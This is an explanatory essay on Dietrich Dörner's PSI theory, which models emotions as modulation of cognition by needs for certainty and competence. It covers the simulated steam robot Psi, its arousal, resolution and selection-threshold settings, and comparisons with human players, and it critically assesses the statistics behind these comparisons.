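# Dietrich Dörner's PSI theory of emotions as modulation of cognition

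## The needs and signals from which the theory starts

PSI theory is a psychological theory of how needs, thinking and emotion together control what a person does. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed it at the University of Bamberg from the 1980s onwards. It treats an emotion as a state of the whole system as it perceives, remembers, plans and acts. Its main claim about emotion is that the mind has no separate part for producing fear, anger or joy.

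Dörner, Schaub and Detje (2001), in *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The life of Psi"), argue from everyday experience that a psychology that studies thinking, feeling and wanting separately will miss how the three affect each other. Nobody works on a hard problem for long without getting annoyed at the missing answer, or feeling proud of an idea and then helpless when it fails. The motive can change too, so that a person who set out to solve the problem ends up wanting only to avoid embarrassment. Later in the paper, they describe falling need levels and a few settings of mental processing, then remark that they have been talking about emotions all along without using the word. They hold that these concepts can replace the concept of emotion.

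Dörner and Starker (2004), in *Should successful agents have Emotions?*, call emotion "a controlling system". They use the term for two running estimates (how unpredictable the surroundings are, and how well the organism can cope with problems) and the effects of those estimates on action and thought. They list no separate component that does the feeling, though the term may suggest one.

Dörner took the chair of general psychology at Bamberg in 1979, won the Leibniz Prize, Germany's highest research award, in 1986, and directed the university's Institute for Theoretical Psychology from 1991 until 2005, according to Academia Europaea's *Dietrich Dörner*. Much of his work was on complex problem solving, the study of how people handle situations with many connected variables that change by themselves and are partly hidden. An early version of the theory appeared in *Ein System zur Handlungsregulation*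 ("A system for the regulation of action", 1988), written with Schaub, Stäudel and Strohschneider. The article *Wissen, Emotionen und Handlungsregulation oder die Vernunft der Gefühle* ("Knowledge, emotions and the regulation of action, or the reason of feelings") followed in 1993. Two books then set out the theory at length: *Bauplan für eine Seele* ("Blueprint for a soul", 1999) and *Die Mechanik des Seelenwagens* (2002), the second written with a group of colleagues. The main account in English is Dörner and Güss's *PSI* (2013), which also covers the theory's proposed basis in the brain. Julius Kuhl's "personality systems interactions" theory, whose history *Becoming who you are* recounts, has the same abbreviation but is unrelated.

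### A steam engine on an island

Dörner's group turned part of the theory into a computer program that simulates a robot called Psi. The robot has wheels, a boiler, a burner, one large eye and two pairs of nose-like organs, one pair for sensing moisture and one for smelling oil. It runs on steam, so it needs water and fuel, which it gets from oily plants such as sunflowers and hazelnuts. Dörner and colleagues chose a steam engine because nobody takes one for a living thing. They reason that if it starts to behave like a living thing, the principles built into it are general principles of life and do not depend on a biological body.

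Psi lives on an island. In the 2001 version, the island has 45 places, each with a different combination of things such as trees, bushes, puddles, caves and heaps of stones. Psi can move in eight compass directions, and it can take, sieve, suck at, hammer or shake an object once it is close. Some of these actions work only under certain conditions. For example, a move east from a place with a tree and a puddle may succeed only if two tufts of grass also grow there. At some places, falling rocks or branches damage the robot. Psi knows none of this at the start. Because it uses up both fuel and water, it cannot stay beside the first sunflower it finds and must keep moving between sources.

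Psi has three needs that Dörner and colleagues call material: water, fuel and the avoidance of damage. Psi could get by with only these, but they expect it to survive better if it also has "informational" needs, which only information can satisfy. One is the need for certainty, meaning that events turn out as expected. Another is the need for competence, meaning that the agent can satisfy its needs and have effects on the world. *The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving* (Güss, Burger and Dörner, 2017) lists five basic human needs: the existential needs (thirst, hunger and the avoidance of pain, counted as one), sexuality, affiliation, certainty and competence.

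Affiliation is the need for contact with others. It is satisfied by "legitimacy signals", which are signs that one is all right in the eyes of the group. People respond to a smile or a caress without any learning, and groups invent further signals. For example, a punk feels good on seeing another mohawk. The need matters little to Psi on its own island, and Dörner and colleagues largely leave the social side out of the 2001 paper. In *Der agentenorientierte, sozionische Ansatz mit PSI*, Dörner, Levi and colleagues describe a companion project with computer scientists at Stuttgart, which set out to give several agents this need and see whether bonds, groups and conflicts would form. In the 2001 paper, Dörner and colleagues already predict that the need for affiliation will produce altruistic behaviour if an agent can get legitimacy signals only by satisfying the needs of others.

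### From a need to a motive

The theory defines a need without reference to feeling. Dörner and colleagues picture each need as a tank of water with a mark on the side showing the set value, the level at which the water should stand. When the water falls below the mark, the gap is the deficit, and the need is the signal that a deficit of that size exists. They compare this to how a refrigerator keeps its temperature.

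Each need has a "motivator", a unit that adds up these signals over time. Its activity is the logarithm of the sum, so it rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Under a constant shortage, for instance, it rises as much between the tenth and twentieth time steps as between the twentieth and fortieth. Elsewhere in the same paper, Dörner and colleagues use a simpler rule, in which the strength of a need is proportional to the present deficit. They mention accumulation over time and extra weight for the existential needs as possible refinements. A small shortage that persists therefore strengthens the need over time only under the first rule.

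Psi relies on memory to find what it needs, because a need such as thirst does not include the way to water. When Psi satisfies a need at some place, its memory of the place becomes linked to that need's motivator, and the place becomes a goal. Dörner and colleagues give the example of a person who once satisfied their hunger at the sausage stand on the market square in Coburg and will think of that stand when hungry again. Places where Psi suffered damage become negative goals, which it tries to avoid. A need with a goal attached is a motive, which can start, steer and sustain an action until Psi reaches the goal.

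Usually several motives are active at once, and only one can have control. The theory settles the contest with a multiplication:

motive strength = strength of the need × expected success

Psi pursues the motive with the highest product of need strength and expected success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its need for water is 0.6 and its need for fuel is 0.4. It knows of no water nearby and puts its chance of finding any at 0.3, while a familiar field of sunflowers gives it a 0.8 chance of finding fuel. Water scores 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and fuel scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so Psi heads for the sunflowers even though its need for water is greater. On the way, its need for water rises to 0.7 and it reaches a place from which it remembers a short path to a pond, which raises its expected success to 0.9. Water now scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so Psi switches to seeking water unless the selection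 threshold, a setting that protects the current aim against competing motives, is high enough to prevent it.

The reasoning behind the rule is that satisfying a strong need matters more than satisfying a weak one, and that effort toward an unreachable goal is wasted. Taken literally, the product is zero for any need with no expected success, no matter how strong the need is. But in the simulations, a thirsty Psi that knows of no water searches by trial and error, so presumably its expectation of success stays above zero even in complete ignorance.

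The rule also distinguishes PSI theory from Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which lower needs must be met before higher ones can motivate anyone. Güss and colleagues point out that PSI theory has no such order. The need for certainty can take priority over hunger if hunger is mild or no food is within reach.

### What fills and drains certainty and competence

Certainty and competence have tanks like the others, but events of almost any kind can fill or drain them. A certainty signal is anything that turns out as expected. When a stone thrown into a pond makes rings, or a pigeon pounces on a dropped piece of bread, the certainty level rises a little. Dörner and colleagues also give the example of a walker who sees a storm coming and gets drenched. The drenching is unpleasant, but it is still a certainty signal, because the certainty level measures only how well events match expectations.

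An uncertainty signal is an unexpected event or an action with an unexpected result. Not knowing something is also an uncertainty signal, such as when Psi is thirsty and cannot recall a place with water, or recalls one but cannot think of a way to get there. This is why certainty drops sharply when Psi enters a new world and recovers as it learns. Low certainty pushes Psi towards "specific exploration", in which it watches the thing it does not understand or plays with it to see what happens.

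The competence level rises with efficiency signals and falls with inefficiency signals. Every satisfied need is an efficiency signal, and Dörner, Levi and colleagues specify that the signal is larger the stronger the need was beforehand. Having an effect on the environment also raises the level, even if the effect is not useful; the example in the 2001 paper is someone wrecking a telephone box. Failed attempts lower the level, and it also falls slowly by itself. A Psi that has mastered its island satisfies every need before it grows strong, so its efficiency signals are always small. Its competence therefore drifts downwards and it goes looking for adventure, which in people one would call boredom.

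The most consequential rule is that any unmet need counts as an inefficiency signal and drains competence for as long as it lasts. During a long thirst, Psi's need for water grows and its estimate of its own abilities shrinks, because a persistent need is evidence that those abilities are not up to the task. Güss and colleagues make the same point by saying that the need for competence becomes active whenever any other need does.

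Since the source of a signal makes no difference, success in one matter can also make up for failure in another. Domeier, Sachse and Schäfer (2018), in *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions*, illustrate this with a student who is stuck on a research paper, gets one inefficiency signal after another, and gets up to do the dishes. Doing the dishes doesn't advance the paper, but it restores some feeling of being effective while the deadline approaches.

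The levels of competence and certainty can move in opposite directions. If Psi finds a pond unexpectedly and drinks, competence rises because it has satisfied a need, but the surprise counts against certainty. If Psi foresees a rockfall but fails to escape it, competence falls, while the correct prediction counts towards certainty. Both results follow from the definitions of the two levels, and they show why a single scale from good to bad could not represent both.

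It is harder to show whether people keep such levels. Güss and colleagues look for them in the recorded thoughts of a participant who commanded fire engines and helicopters in a computer simulation of forest fires. They take remarks such as "Guess I'm not clear how to get trucks right to the fire" as signs of the needs for certainty and competence. But they also read the same remark as evidence of Maslow's need for esteem and of the need for achievement in David McClelland's theory of motivation, so the record illustrates the concepts but cannot be used to choose between the theories.

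### Why a small surprise can startle

When a signal arrives, the level first moves past its new value and then returns to it. Dörner and colleagues give an example with numbers chosen for illustration. Certainty stands at 0.9 when an uncertainty signal of strength 0.1 arrives. The signal alone would lower certainty to 0.8, but the system adds an overshoot of 100 per cent, which doubles the drop to 0.2 and brings certainty down to 0.7. The overshoot then fades, more or less quickly, and certainty settles at 0.8.

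In technical terms, they write, the system adds a measurement of change to the measurement of the state:

reading = level + overshoot factor × latest change

With a factor of 1, the reading just after the signal is 0.8 + 1 × (−0.1) = 0.7. Once the level stops changing, the second term is zero and the reading is 0.8. The same holds for good news and for competence, so a success briefly lifts the reading above its lasting value.

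The brief dip in certainty produces the startle. A fall in certainty raises arousal (the general readiness to act), and a sudden deep fall raises it strongly. Psi then usually drops its current aim for a while and turns to its surroundings, the orienting reaction that Ivan Pavlov described in animals. An onlooker would say that Psi has had a fright. On the simulated face that Dörner's group gave the robot, a sudden fall in certainty combined with low competence shows as wide eyes, an open mouth and raised brows.

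The speed of the change matters as much as its size. In another invented case, the same loss arrives as ten signals of 0.01, with enough time between them for each overshoot to fade. Certainty still ends at 0.8, but the reading never dips more than 0.01 below its lasting value, so Psi is never startled.

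## How the three settings change thinking and produce fear, anger and joy

Three settings, which Dörner calls modulators, change how Psi perceives, remembers, plans and acts. The first is arousal. When Psi is startled, a fall in certainty raises its arousal, which makes it drop its current aim. The second is the resolution level, which is how exactly Psi compares one thing with another. The third is the selection threshold, which protects the current aim against rival motives.

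Dörner and colleagues begin their account of Psi's life with an episode of thirst. Psi dimly remembers a place with water but can't think of how to get there. It tries one thing after another, hardly thinking any more, and ends up at a place where stones fall from a crumbling rock face and damage it. Psi knows this place and would normally avoid it, but under the pressure of its thirst it pays no attention to its surroundings.

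### What each setting does

Arousal rises with the number and strength of active motivators. Certainty and competence have motivators too, so prolonged thirst raises arousal both directly and by lowering competence. If Psi cannot recall where the water is, it also loses certainty, which raises arousal further.

In animals and people, arousal tenses the muscles, makes the heart work harder, makes breathing faster and deeper, and widens the pupils. In Psi, it makes the burner heat more strongly and raises the steam pressure, so that Psi can act at once. This presumably uses more fuel, but the larger drawbacks come through the other two settings, which both depend on arousal.

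As arousal rises, the resolution level falls. This affects much of what Psi does, because it compares things all the time. It recognises an object by guessing what it is and checking the guess. For example, if a short line belongs to the left eye of a face, another line should lie a little higher and further left. Dörner, Levi and colleagues explain that Psi makes fewer such comparisons at a lower resolution level. This saves time, but Psi can miss differences and treat things that are only similar as the same. The German papers call this "overinclusiveness" and regard it as the drawback of speed.

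One of Psi's recorded runs can illustrate how a lower resolution level makes Psi more likely to mistake one place for another. In this simplified world, six-digit codes stand for places. Psi is thirsty, needs to reach 101 000, and plans a route to 101 110 because that place is fairly similar. The two codes differ in the fourth and fifth digits. Psi detects that it has not arrived and reaches the water after two more actions. Suppose instead that a low resolution level let Psi compare only three randomly chosen digits (the numbers of digits compared here are invented). Of the 20 ways to choose three digits from six, 4 miss both differences, so Psi would mistake the place for its goal with a probability of 4/20 = 0.2. The probability would be 6/15 = 0.4 with two digits and 4/6, or about 0.67, with one.

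Plans suffer in the same way. Psi plans by choosing an action that fits its present place, working out from memory where the action would lead, and taking the result as the start of the next step. It continues until it reaches something that resembles a goal or until nothing more occurs to it. If a chain gets stuck, Psi goes back to an earlier link and tries a different branch. Coarse comparison affects all of this:

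- The conditions for an action seem to hold when they do not. A move east that needs two tufts of grass looks possible without them.
- An imagined place passes for the goal too early, so the plan stops too soon.
- Different routes look alike, so Psi branches less and considers fewer alternatives.

These errors make the goal seem nearer than it is, so the plans are overoptimistic as well as short and rough. Coarse comparison could presumably also make Psi mistake a harmless place for a dangerous one and become too pessimistic, but Dörner and colleagues mention only the optimistic errors. Dörner and Starker add that recall becomes shallow and conservative when the resolution level is low.

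Forgetting has a similar effect because it leaves gaps in Psi's memories, which make different things look alike. Dörner and colleagues see some benefit in this, since plans built from incomplete memories are sometimes creative solutions. But forgotten details do not return by themselves, whereas the resolution level can recover as soon as arousal drops.

The selection threshold also depends on arousal, and Dörner, Levi and colleagues state the direction: it rises when arousal rises. A simple way to write the rule would be that Psi changes its aim only if

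strength of the rival motive > strength of the current motive + selection threshold

In the earlier example, the motive to seek fuel had a strength of 0.32, and the motive to seek water rose to 0.63 near the pond. With a threshold of 0.2, Psi switches to seeking water, because 0.63 is more than 0.52 (0.32 + 0.2). With a threshold of 0.4, the water motive would have to exceed 0.72, so Psi keeps seeking fuel and walks past the pond.

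A high threshold helps Psi finish what it has started and ignore distractions, but it also makes Psi miss sudden opportunities and fail to respond to unexpected dangers. With a low threshold, Psi readily drinks when it comes across water, but it also breaks off explorations before it has learned anything from them.

### An obstacle on the way to water

Besides changing these settings, low certainty and low competence affect what Psi tends to do. When certainty falls, Psi interrupts its current aim more often to check its surroundings for danger or change, a behavior called background control. It also becomes more inclined to explore or flee. Exploration is more likely if competence is still fairly high, and flight is more likely if it is low. Besides running away, Psi may flee by retreating to places where it knows what to expect, or by no longer looking at whatever has proved unpredictable.

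Low competence makes Psi look for efficiency signals. Dörner and colleagues give human examples. One person throws a teacup at the wall, because the crash is at least an effect. Another takes on a difficult but manageable task, such as writing a poem or a computer program. Eating cake also helps, because it satisfies a need, as does being with people who like you, since they would probably help if you were in trouble.

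If someone puts an unexpected obstacle in Psi's way while it is going to a watering place, its certainty falls and its arousal rises. Removing the obstacle is difficult, so competence falls too and arousal rises further. Psi interrupts what it was doing and turns to the obstacle. What it does next depends on how much competence it has left.

With medium competence, Psi attacks the obstacle. Dörner and colleagues analyse this aggression as a mixture of exploring and looking for an effect. The attack is fairly blind because high arousal has lowered the resolution level, so it may not work very well. With low competence, Psi flees, or approaches very hesitantly and watches the obstacle without tackling it. With very high competence, arousal rises less, and Psi explores the obstacle calmly.

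Each of these outcomes can change. An attack that fails may turn into flight and resignation, or into a fiercer attack. A Psi that fled at first may attack later, after watching the obstacle for a while and finding that it can cope with it. If surprises keep coming, certainty keeps falling and lowers competence too. A Psi whose competence falls quickly ends up anxious and constantly checks its surroundings.

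The descriptions of high competence differ slightly. Dörner, Levi and colleagues say that low certainty with high competence produces high arousal and rather aggressive exploration, which they compare to the Grimms' tale of the boy who set out to learn what fear was. In the obstacle example, very high competence produces calm. Both can be right if high competence leads to aggressive exploration and only very high competence leads to calm, but neither paper gives a threshold between the two levels.

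### Fear, anger and joy compared

The table's rows for fear and anger are based on the obstacle example and the rules that arousal lowers the resolution level and raises the threshold. Dörner and colleagues give no profile for joy, so its row applies the same rules to a satisfied need.

| Emotion | Certainty | Competence | Arousal | Resolution level | Selection threshold | What Psi is inclined to do |
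|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | low | low | high | low | high | flee, hesitate, stay in familiar places, check for danger |
| Anger | falling | reduced, but still medium | high | low | high | attack the obstacle, act fast with little planning |
| Joy | rising if Psi expected the success | rising | falling | rising | falling | relax, then turn to the next need |

Each of the three settings shifts in the same direction in fear as in anger. The degree may differ, since a Psi with less competence left should be even more aroused. The two emotions differ in how much competence remains and in the resulting inclination to flee or attack, so the three settings alone do not define an emotion.

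In Dörner's account, arousal drives both the resolution level and the selection threshold, so the three settings move together. Alone, they would be enough to distinguish a calm Psi from an excited one, but not much else. Distinguishing fear, anger and joy also depends on Psi's certainty, competence and inclinations to act.

Dörner and Starker describe anger more briefly, as a sudden fall in competence that raises arousal, lowers the resolution level and leads to swift, risky action. This description alone would not distinguish anger from fear, because the obstacle example predicts flight if competence was already low before it fell.

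Joy gets much less attention in these texts. Dörner and colleagues mention that Psi is pleased when it reaches a goal, and they show a face expressing "pure joy". But they leave joy off their list of emotions the model can account for, which includes anger, fear, helplessness, curiosity and astonishment. By their rules, a drink satisfies a need and raises competence, while arousal falls because one motivator has subsided. This describes relief or contentment quite well, but it less easily explains why someone jumps up and down after winning a race.

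The three settings leave out pleasure, which Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist whose MicroPsi programs build on Dörner's theory, makes explicit. Bach (2016), in *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture*, treats an emotion as a combination of modulator settings and "valence", a dimension that runs from distress to pleasure. Satisfying a need produces a pleasure signal, and frustrating it produces a distress signal. These signals also teach the agent which situations to seek and which to avoid. In this account, joy is high arousal with a strong pleasure signal, and bliss is the same signal with low arousal. Since bodily needs often involve high arousal, Bach expects bliss to come mostly from other sources, such as beauty.

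This separates joy from anger even when arousal is high in both. Bach's slides credit the dimension to Dörner's 1999 book, so it is not entirely Bach's addition. Dörner and colleagues also describe the competence level as a kind of running balance of pleasure and displeasure, but such a balance is a poor measure of any particular pleasure. A hungry person with a long record of failure can still enjoy a meal, and Bach's signal represents the pleasure of that meal.

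If needs cause arousal, as in Bach's version, then satisfying a need should lower arousal just as the pleasure arrives. Joy with high arousal would have to be brief, unless other needs are still active or arousal takes a while to fade. That may well be true of joy, but his version needs a rule for how fast arousal falls.

Bach also ties emotions more closely to their objects than Dörner does. In Bach's scheme, fear involves an expected bad event, while anxiety comes from uncertainty and low competence without any particular event. Dörner and colleagues use both German words, *Furcht* and *Angst*, without giving them separate profiles. Their theory could accommodate the distinction, since Psi remembers places where it suffered damage and can expect to end up in one.

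### Where the rules pull against each other

The rules for planning are hard to reconcile. Dörner and colleagues write that falling certainty makes Psi hesitate and plan longer, and that low competence does the same because Psi does not trust its abilities. Yet both raise arousal, which lowers the resolution level and makes plans short. Low competence can also shorten planning directly. A discouraged Psi gives up searching its memory too early, and a long spell of fruitless planning lowers competence until Psi stops planning altogether.

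One way to resolve this is to separate the time Psi spends planning from the length of its plans. A frightened Psi could spend a long time going over plans that are each only two steps long, much as a worried person returns to the same few thoughts. Alternatively, a sudden fall in certainty may cause a hasty reaction, while lasting low certainty may cause long deliberation once the initial arousal has faded. In the paper's example of the slower response, Psi knows where to drink, but its certainty is low, so it considers what it would do if that water disappeared and tries to remember another source.

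Both readings are plausible, but the paper does not specify which is correct or how much weight each opposing effect has. Without those weights, the theory cannot predict whether an uncertain person will brood or rush.

Background control and the selection threshold conflict in a similar way. Falling certainty raises arousal, which raises the threshold and protects the current aim. But falling certainty also increases background control, which interrupts the aim. Dörner and colleagues write that when certainty is very low, background control can destroy almost all consistency in Psi's behaviour, and Psi does little except scan its surroundings for danger.

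Part of this conflict is only apparent. The threshold determines whether another motive can replace the current one, while a check may be just a look around, so a thirsty Psi could look up every few steps and still refuse to leave its path for a sunflower. But a high threshold is also supposed to make Psi less responsive to stimuli outside its task and to unexpected dangers, and the checks are meant to detect such dangers. In the episode with the falling stones, Psi could not recall a way to the water. This counts as uncertainty and should have made it look around more, but it looked neither right nor left.

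Bach makes the frequency of these checks a separate setting, which he calls the securing rate, so an agent's vigilance can vary independently of its stubbornness. Anger and anxiety can then have different settings, which Dörner's three modulators do not allow. In Bach's profiles, anxiety has frequent checks and anger has a high selection threshold.

### The emotions Psi lacks, and whether it feels anything

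Dörner and colleagues say that Psi cannot have love, jealousy, pride or grief, though much depends on what one means by the words. Psi can be depressed, and it "loves" certain places in the sense that it keeps returning to them because they satisfy its needs. But it cannot grieve over something that will never come back, or love in the sense of a mixture of affiliation and sexuality with hopes and fears.

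Dörner and colleagues argue that Psi cannot grieve because it cannot observe itself. To grieve, it would have to look back on its life, recognise that a person or place had helped to satisfy many of its needs, and understand that this will never happen again. Grief also involves a loss of hope, which Psi could grasp only if it could compare the life it had with the one it now expects. They regard this as a limit of the current program and write that they already know how to add self-observation.

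The explanation works well for grief, but less well for the others. Psi's needs do not include sexuality and it lives alone, so by their own definition it could not love anyone even if it could observe itself, and it has no rival to be jealous of. Whether the explanation works for pride depends on how pride is defined. Bach describes it as high competence combined with "internal legitimacy", the satisfaction of living up to social norms one has adopted. If that is enough for pride, an agent needs norms and a measure of how well it meets them, but perhaps not a view of its life as a whole.

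Dörner and colleagues make a much bolder claim about helplessness. They linked prewritten sentences to Psi's internal states so that it "thinks aloud". After several failed attempts to reach water, Psi announces that it is all too hard and that it can't manage. Dörner and colleagues deny that the programmers put this in to make Psi seem human. They write, "Psi feels helpless in this situation!" Their reason is that its competence level really has fallen. Likewise, Psi really is very aroused when it announces that it is.

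When Psi says "I can't manage," the sentence comes from a state that also changes how it explores, plans and gives up. An actor can say the same words without losing confidence. This difference answers the objection that the robot is only acting. Bach likewise distinguishes having an emotion from behaving as if one had it.

But a state can do all this without anyone feeling it. The falling competence level explains why the sentence appears and why Psi becomes hesitant, and it would explain both equally well if Psi felt nothing. Dörner and colleagues warn readers not to take the "I" in Psi's sentences seriously, since Psi has no awareness of itself. They could reply that one can feel helpless without reflecting on it, as a baby or a dog presumably can. That would explain why Psi could have helplessness but not grief. They would still have to show that a low competence level is enough for the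 feeling, and the paper shows only that the level is low.

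## What the simulations and experiments show

Dörner's group tested the theory by having people do the same task as Psi. In a computer game set on the island, the player keeps the robot running and collects as many nuggets as possible. Detje writes in *„Insel“* ("Island") that the main requirement for the game's design is that people and Psi can both manage it on their own, so that researchers can compare their behaviour.

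### Matching the behaviour of people

Dörner and Starker compared 20 people who played for two hours with 20 Psis that ran for an equivalent time. They counted eight things, including places visited, nuggets found and breakdowns, in which the robot stops because it lacks water or fuel or has taken too much damage. The canonical correlation between the two groups' counts was .88, which they considered good agreement.

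The 20 Psis had different "personalities", which were fixed values for parameters such as how steeply arousal rises with a need. Dörner and colleagues describe the expected effects of some of these values. A Psi whose competence drops sharply after each failure will soon become discouraged and tend to flee. If its competence also rises sharply after each success, it will swing between jubilation and despair. If its competence rises sharply after success but drops only slightly after failure, it will keep trying whatever happens.

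*The Simulation of Action Strategies of Different Personalities* (Elkady, 2006), a Bamberg dissertation that Dörner supervised, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. It has the same eight counts, group sizes and correlation. Elkady studied how each participant played and set the parameters of one Psi to reproduce it. Six of the 20 participants put nuggets first, for example, and four put the robot's survival first. Elkady also ran groups of 20 Psis with identical parameters, chosen to copy just one of these strategies, and compared them with all 20 people.

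| Average count | People | Psis tuned to each person | Identical Psis, nuggets first | Identical Psis, survival first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful moves | 267 | 327 | 317 | 603 |
| Failed moves | 351 | 297 | 312 | 483 |
| Places visited | 64 | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| Breakdowns | 4.5 | 2.9 | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| Approaches to objects | 292 | 258 | 246 | 325 |
| Successful manipulations | 319 | 213 | 248 | 250 |
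| Failed manipulations | 277 | 241 | 211 | 291 |
| Nuggets | 82 | 81 | 97 | 64 |
| Canonical correlation with people | | .88 | .92 | .89 |

The individually tuned Psis had the lowest correlation. The identical Psis that prioritized nuggets broke down almost three times as often as people, yet their correlation was .92. Those that prioritized survival made more than twice as many successful moves, and their correlation was .89. Because the correlation is about the same for all these groups, it can't show that Psi reproduces differences between people.

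Part of the reason is that a correlation doesn't measure overall level. Anyone who plays this game for two hours will make hundreds of moves and have only a few breakdowns, so any two sets of averages will correlate to some extent. The ordinary correlation across the eight averages in the table is about .93 for the individually tuned Psis and .95 for the identical Psis that put nuggets first.

Another problem is that the canonical correlation weights the counts on each side to make the two sides agree as closely as possible. With eight counts on each side and only 20 pairs of players, even random numbers would usually give a value above .9. Dörner and Starker don't explain how they paired people with Psis, so their .88 is hard to interpret.

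Elkady's simulations of single participants are more informative because one can see where they go wrong. One woman made 674 failed attempts to manipulate objects and visited 37 places, while the Psi meant to reproduce her play made 281 failed attempts and visited 88 places. Elkady writes that this Psi had very low values for the resolution level and the selection threshold, but the parameter table printed for it is identical to the one for a participant with a quite different strategy, presumably by mistake.

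Elkady also summarises two earlier comparisons. In one, from 1998, Bartl and Dörner had 19 people and 19 Psis run a simulated laboratory that makes energy from sugar beet. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they met the laboratory's needs, but the most successful people did better than any Psi. The proposed explanation is that people sometimes change how they think and plan, which Psi cannot do because it lacks language and self-reflection.

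The other comparison, by Dörner in 2003, bears more directly on the claims about emotion. He took one player whom the experimenters had rated "very emotional" and another whom they had rated "cool", and compared their reaction times with those of simulated players. To simulate the emotional player, he made arousal rise very quickly with the strength of the motives. The resulting pattern looked similar to the human one. Dörner at least varied a modulator and looked for its effect, but his evidence is limited to one person of each kind and a judgement that two graphs look alike.

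In 2001, Dörner and colleagues wrote that the best test of Psi is a detailed prediction of what people will do. They said that adjusting Psi until it reproduces behaviour already observed is difficult and counts as some evidence, but is not the ultimate test, because one can always suspect that someone adapted the theory to the data. Elkady's participants played four half-hour sessions, so the data for a predictive test existed. One could set each Psi's parameters from the first two sessions and predict the last two. The prediction for each person should then fit that person better than it fits the other 19.

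### Psi with arousal and resolution fixed

Dörner and Starker also ran the same 20 Psis with arousal and the resolution level fixed at a medium value, which they called the condition without emotions. They compared the two conditions with t-tests. A t-value is the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty of that difference, so values far from zero are unlikely to arise by chance.

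The Psis with variable settings found many more nuggets (t = 14.62) and had fewer breakdowns (t = −7.96). Dörner and Starker plot only these two results, so the directions of the others are inferred from the signs of their t-values. The variable Psis manipulated objects successfully far more often (t = 20.33), with fewer failures (t = −2.71). They made more successful moves (t = 2.92) but visited fewer places (t = −3.05). Failed moves and approaches to objects did not differ significantly. Katrin Hille had fixed the same two settings in a forerunner of Psi in 1997. Dörner and Starker report that the emotional systems were generally more successful there too.

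The paper gives no averages in figures, but one can estimate them if Elkady's individually tuned Psis are the ones with variable settings. Those found 81 nuggets on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. The reported degrees of freedom imply that the fixed Psis hardly varied among themselves, so the difference comes to about

14.62 × 22 / √20 ≈ 72

This leaves roughly 10 nuggets for a fixed Psi. The same calculation gives about 40 successful manipulations, compared with 213, and between five and six breakdowns, compared with about three.

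These differences are very large however many agents one runs, but whether the smaller differences are significant depends on that number. If the averages and the spread stayed the same, running 80 Psis in each condition would double every t-value, raising the one for approaches to objects from a non-significant 1.76 to a significant 3.52. Because it is so easy to run more simulated agents, the size of a difference is a better guide than its significance.

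The experiment shows that this program works much better when arousal and resolution can vary than when they are fixed at this particular value. Dörner and Starker go further and conclude that emotional modulation makes a system more flexible, because it adapts behaviour to the current state of uncertainty and competence. But the fixed Psis had trouble with handling objects, not with getting around the island, where they visited more places than the others. Perhaps a medium resolution level was too coarse for Psi to tell which action works on which object. If so, a higher fixed value might have solved most of the problem without any modulation.

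The label "without emotions" is also too strong. Dörner and Starker did not fix the selection threshold separately, though it may have stayed steady anyway if the program derived it from arousal. The fixed Psis presumably still had their levels of certainty and competence, which are necessary to distinguish fear from anger in the theory.

Several further runs would settle more:

- Fix each setting at many values and compare the variable Psi with the best fixed one. This would show whether modulation beats a well-chosen constant.
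- Fix arousal, resolution and the selection threshold one at a time, then all together, to find out which of them matters.
- Record how the settings change in one Psi and replay them in another. The second Psi's settings would then vary just as much, but without any connection to its own situation. If it does as well as the first, the variation helps and the link to certainty and competence does not.
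- Compare the fixed Psis with people on the same eight counts. If they resemble people as closely as the variable ones do, the modulators did not produce the resemblance.

Dörner and Starker do not report the last comparison, which matters most for a theory of human emotion. A study in the *AISB2004 Affective proceedings* (2004) made a similar comparison with a different model. Feedback based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, controlled the model's settings. With this feedback, the model learned much better and matched the data more closely.

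Elkady began to vary the resolution level by testing 110 combinations of two of its parameters, with everything else unchanged. Seventeen combinations gave results that Elkady considered suitable for simulating people. Among these 17, one parameter ranged from 0 to 1, the whole range tested. Very different resolution settings can therefore produce roughly human counts, so the counts are weak evidence of which setting people have.

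### Changing people's emotions

Experimenters can change how people feel and observe the effect on their problem solving, though they cannot hold a person's arousal fixed for two hours. Spering, Wagener and Funke (2005), in *The role of emotions in complex problem-solving*, did this with 74 students at Heidelberg. Each student ran a simulated forestry business for 50 simulated months in a 90-minute session, planting and felling trees and fighting pests. One group received false praise, another received false criticism, and a control group got no feedback. Students in the first two groups received feedback once after a spatial reasoning test before the game and again halfway through the game, when a window showed them a rank of either 12th or 208th out of 250.

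Students performed about equally well whether they were praised, criticised or given no feedback, with average scores of 62.7, 63.2 and 60.8 respectively. But the criticised students gathered more information. Their score for how much they read in the first five months was 56, compared with 39 for the praised students and 40 for those given no feedback. They were also more likely to read about a measure before using it. Praise did not improve the quality of decisions, although Spering and colleagues had expected it to.

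The researchers caution that the groups' emotions differed only immediately after each round of feedback, and that asking students about their feelings seven times may have weakened the effects. They also note that running many significance tests makes a chance finding more likely.

The study tested a different theory, Klaus Fiedler's, in which bad moods make people attend to detail and good moods make them rely on what they already know. The result is ambiguous for PSI theory because being told that one has done badly should lower competence, and Dörner's rules conflict on whether lower competence makes people more careful or hastier. The extra reading fits only the prediction that they become more careful.

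*Control beliefs moderate emotion influences on complex problem solving* (2003), an earlier manuscript of the study, includes results for arousal that the published version leaves out. Only the second round of criticism raised arousal. The extra reading in the first five months came before that, so it is not evidence against the rule that high arousal makes thinking coarser.

The manuscript also reports that students who thought success depended on themselves did best after praise, while those who attributed it to luck or other people did best with no feedback. The belief that one can influence events is close to Dörner's competence level, so the result seems to support giving competence a central role, although the interaction between belief and feedback appeared only in men. The beliefs were also lasting traits, whereas the competence level is supposed to change from moment to moment.

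The lack of an effect on performance in Heidelberg does not contradict the large effect Dörner and Starker found, because they removed part of the modulation, while every Heidelberg student still had whatever modulation people have. A closer test of the theory would raise people's arousal without making them feel less competent, then measure how often they confuse similar places and how readily they switch aims.

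### What later programs add

Other simulations placed many agents together. Elkady describes Dörner's "Psi-mice", simplified agents that remember friends and enemies. They have no need for aggression and a built-in reluctance to bite. When there were few mice, each had many friends and few enemies, but enmities increased as the population grew. Where food and water were scarce, the mice became very aggressive, and their need for competence stayed low because aggression satisfied it.

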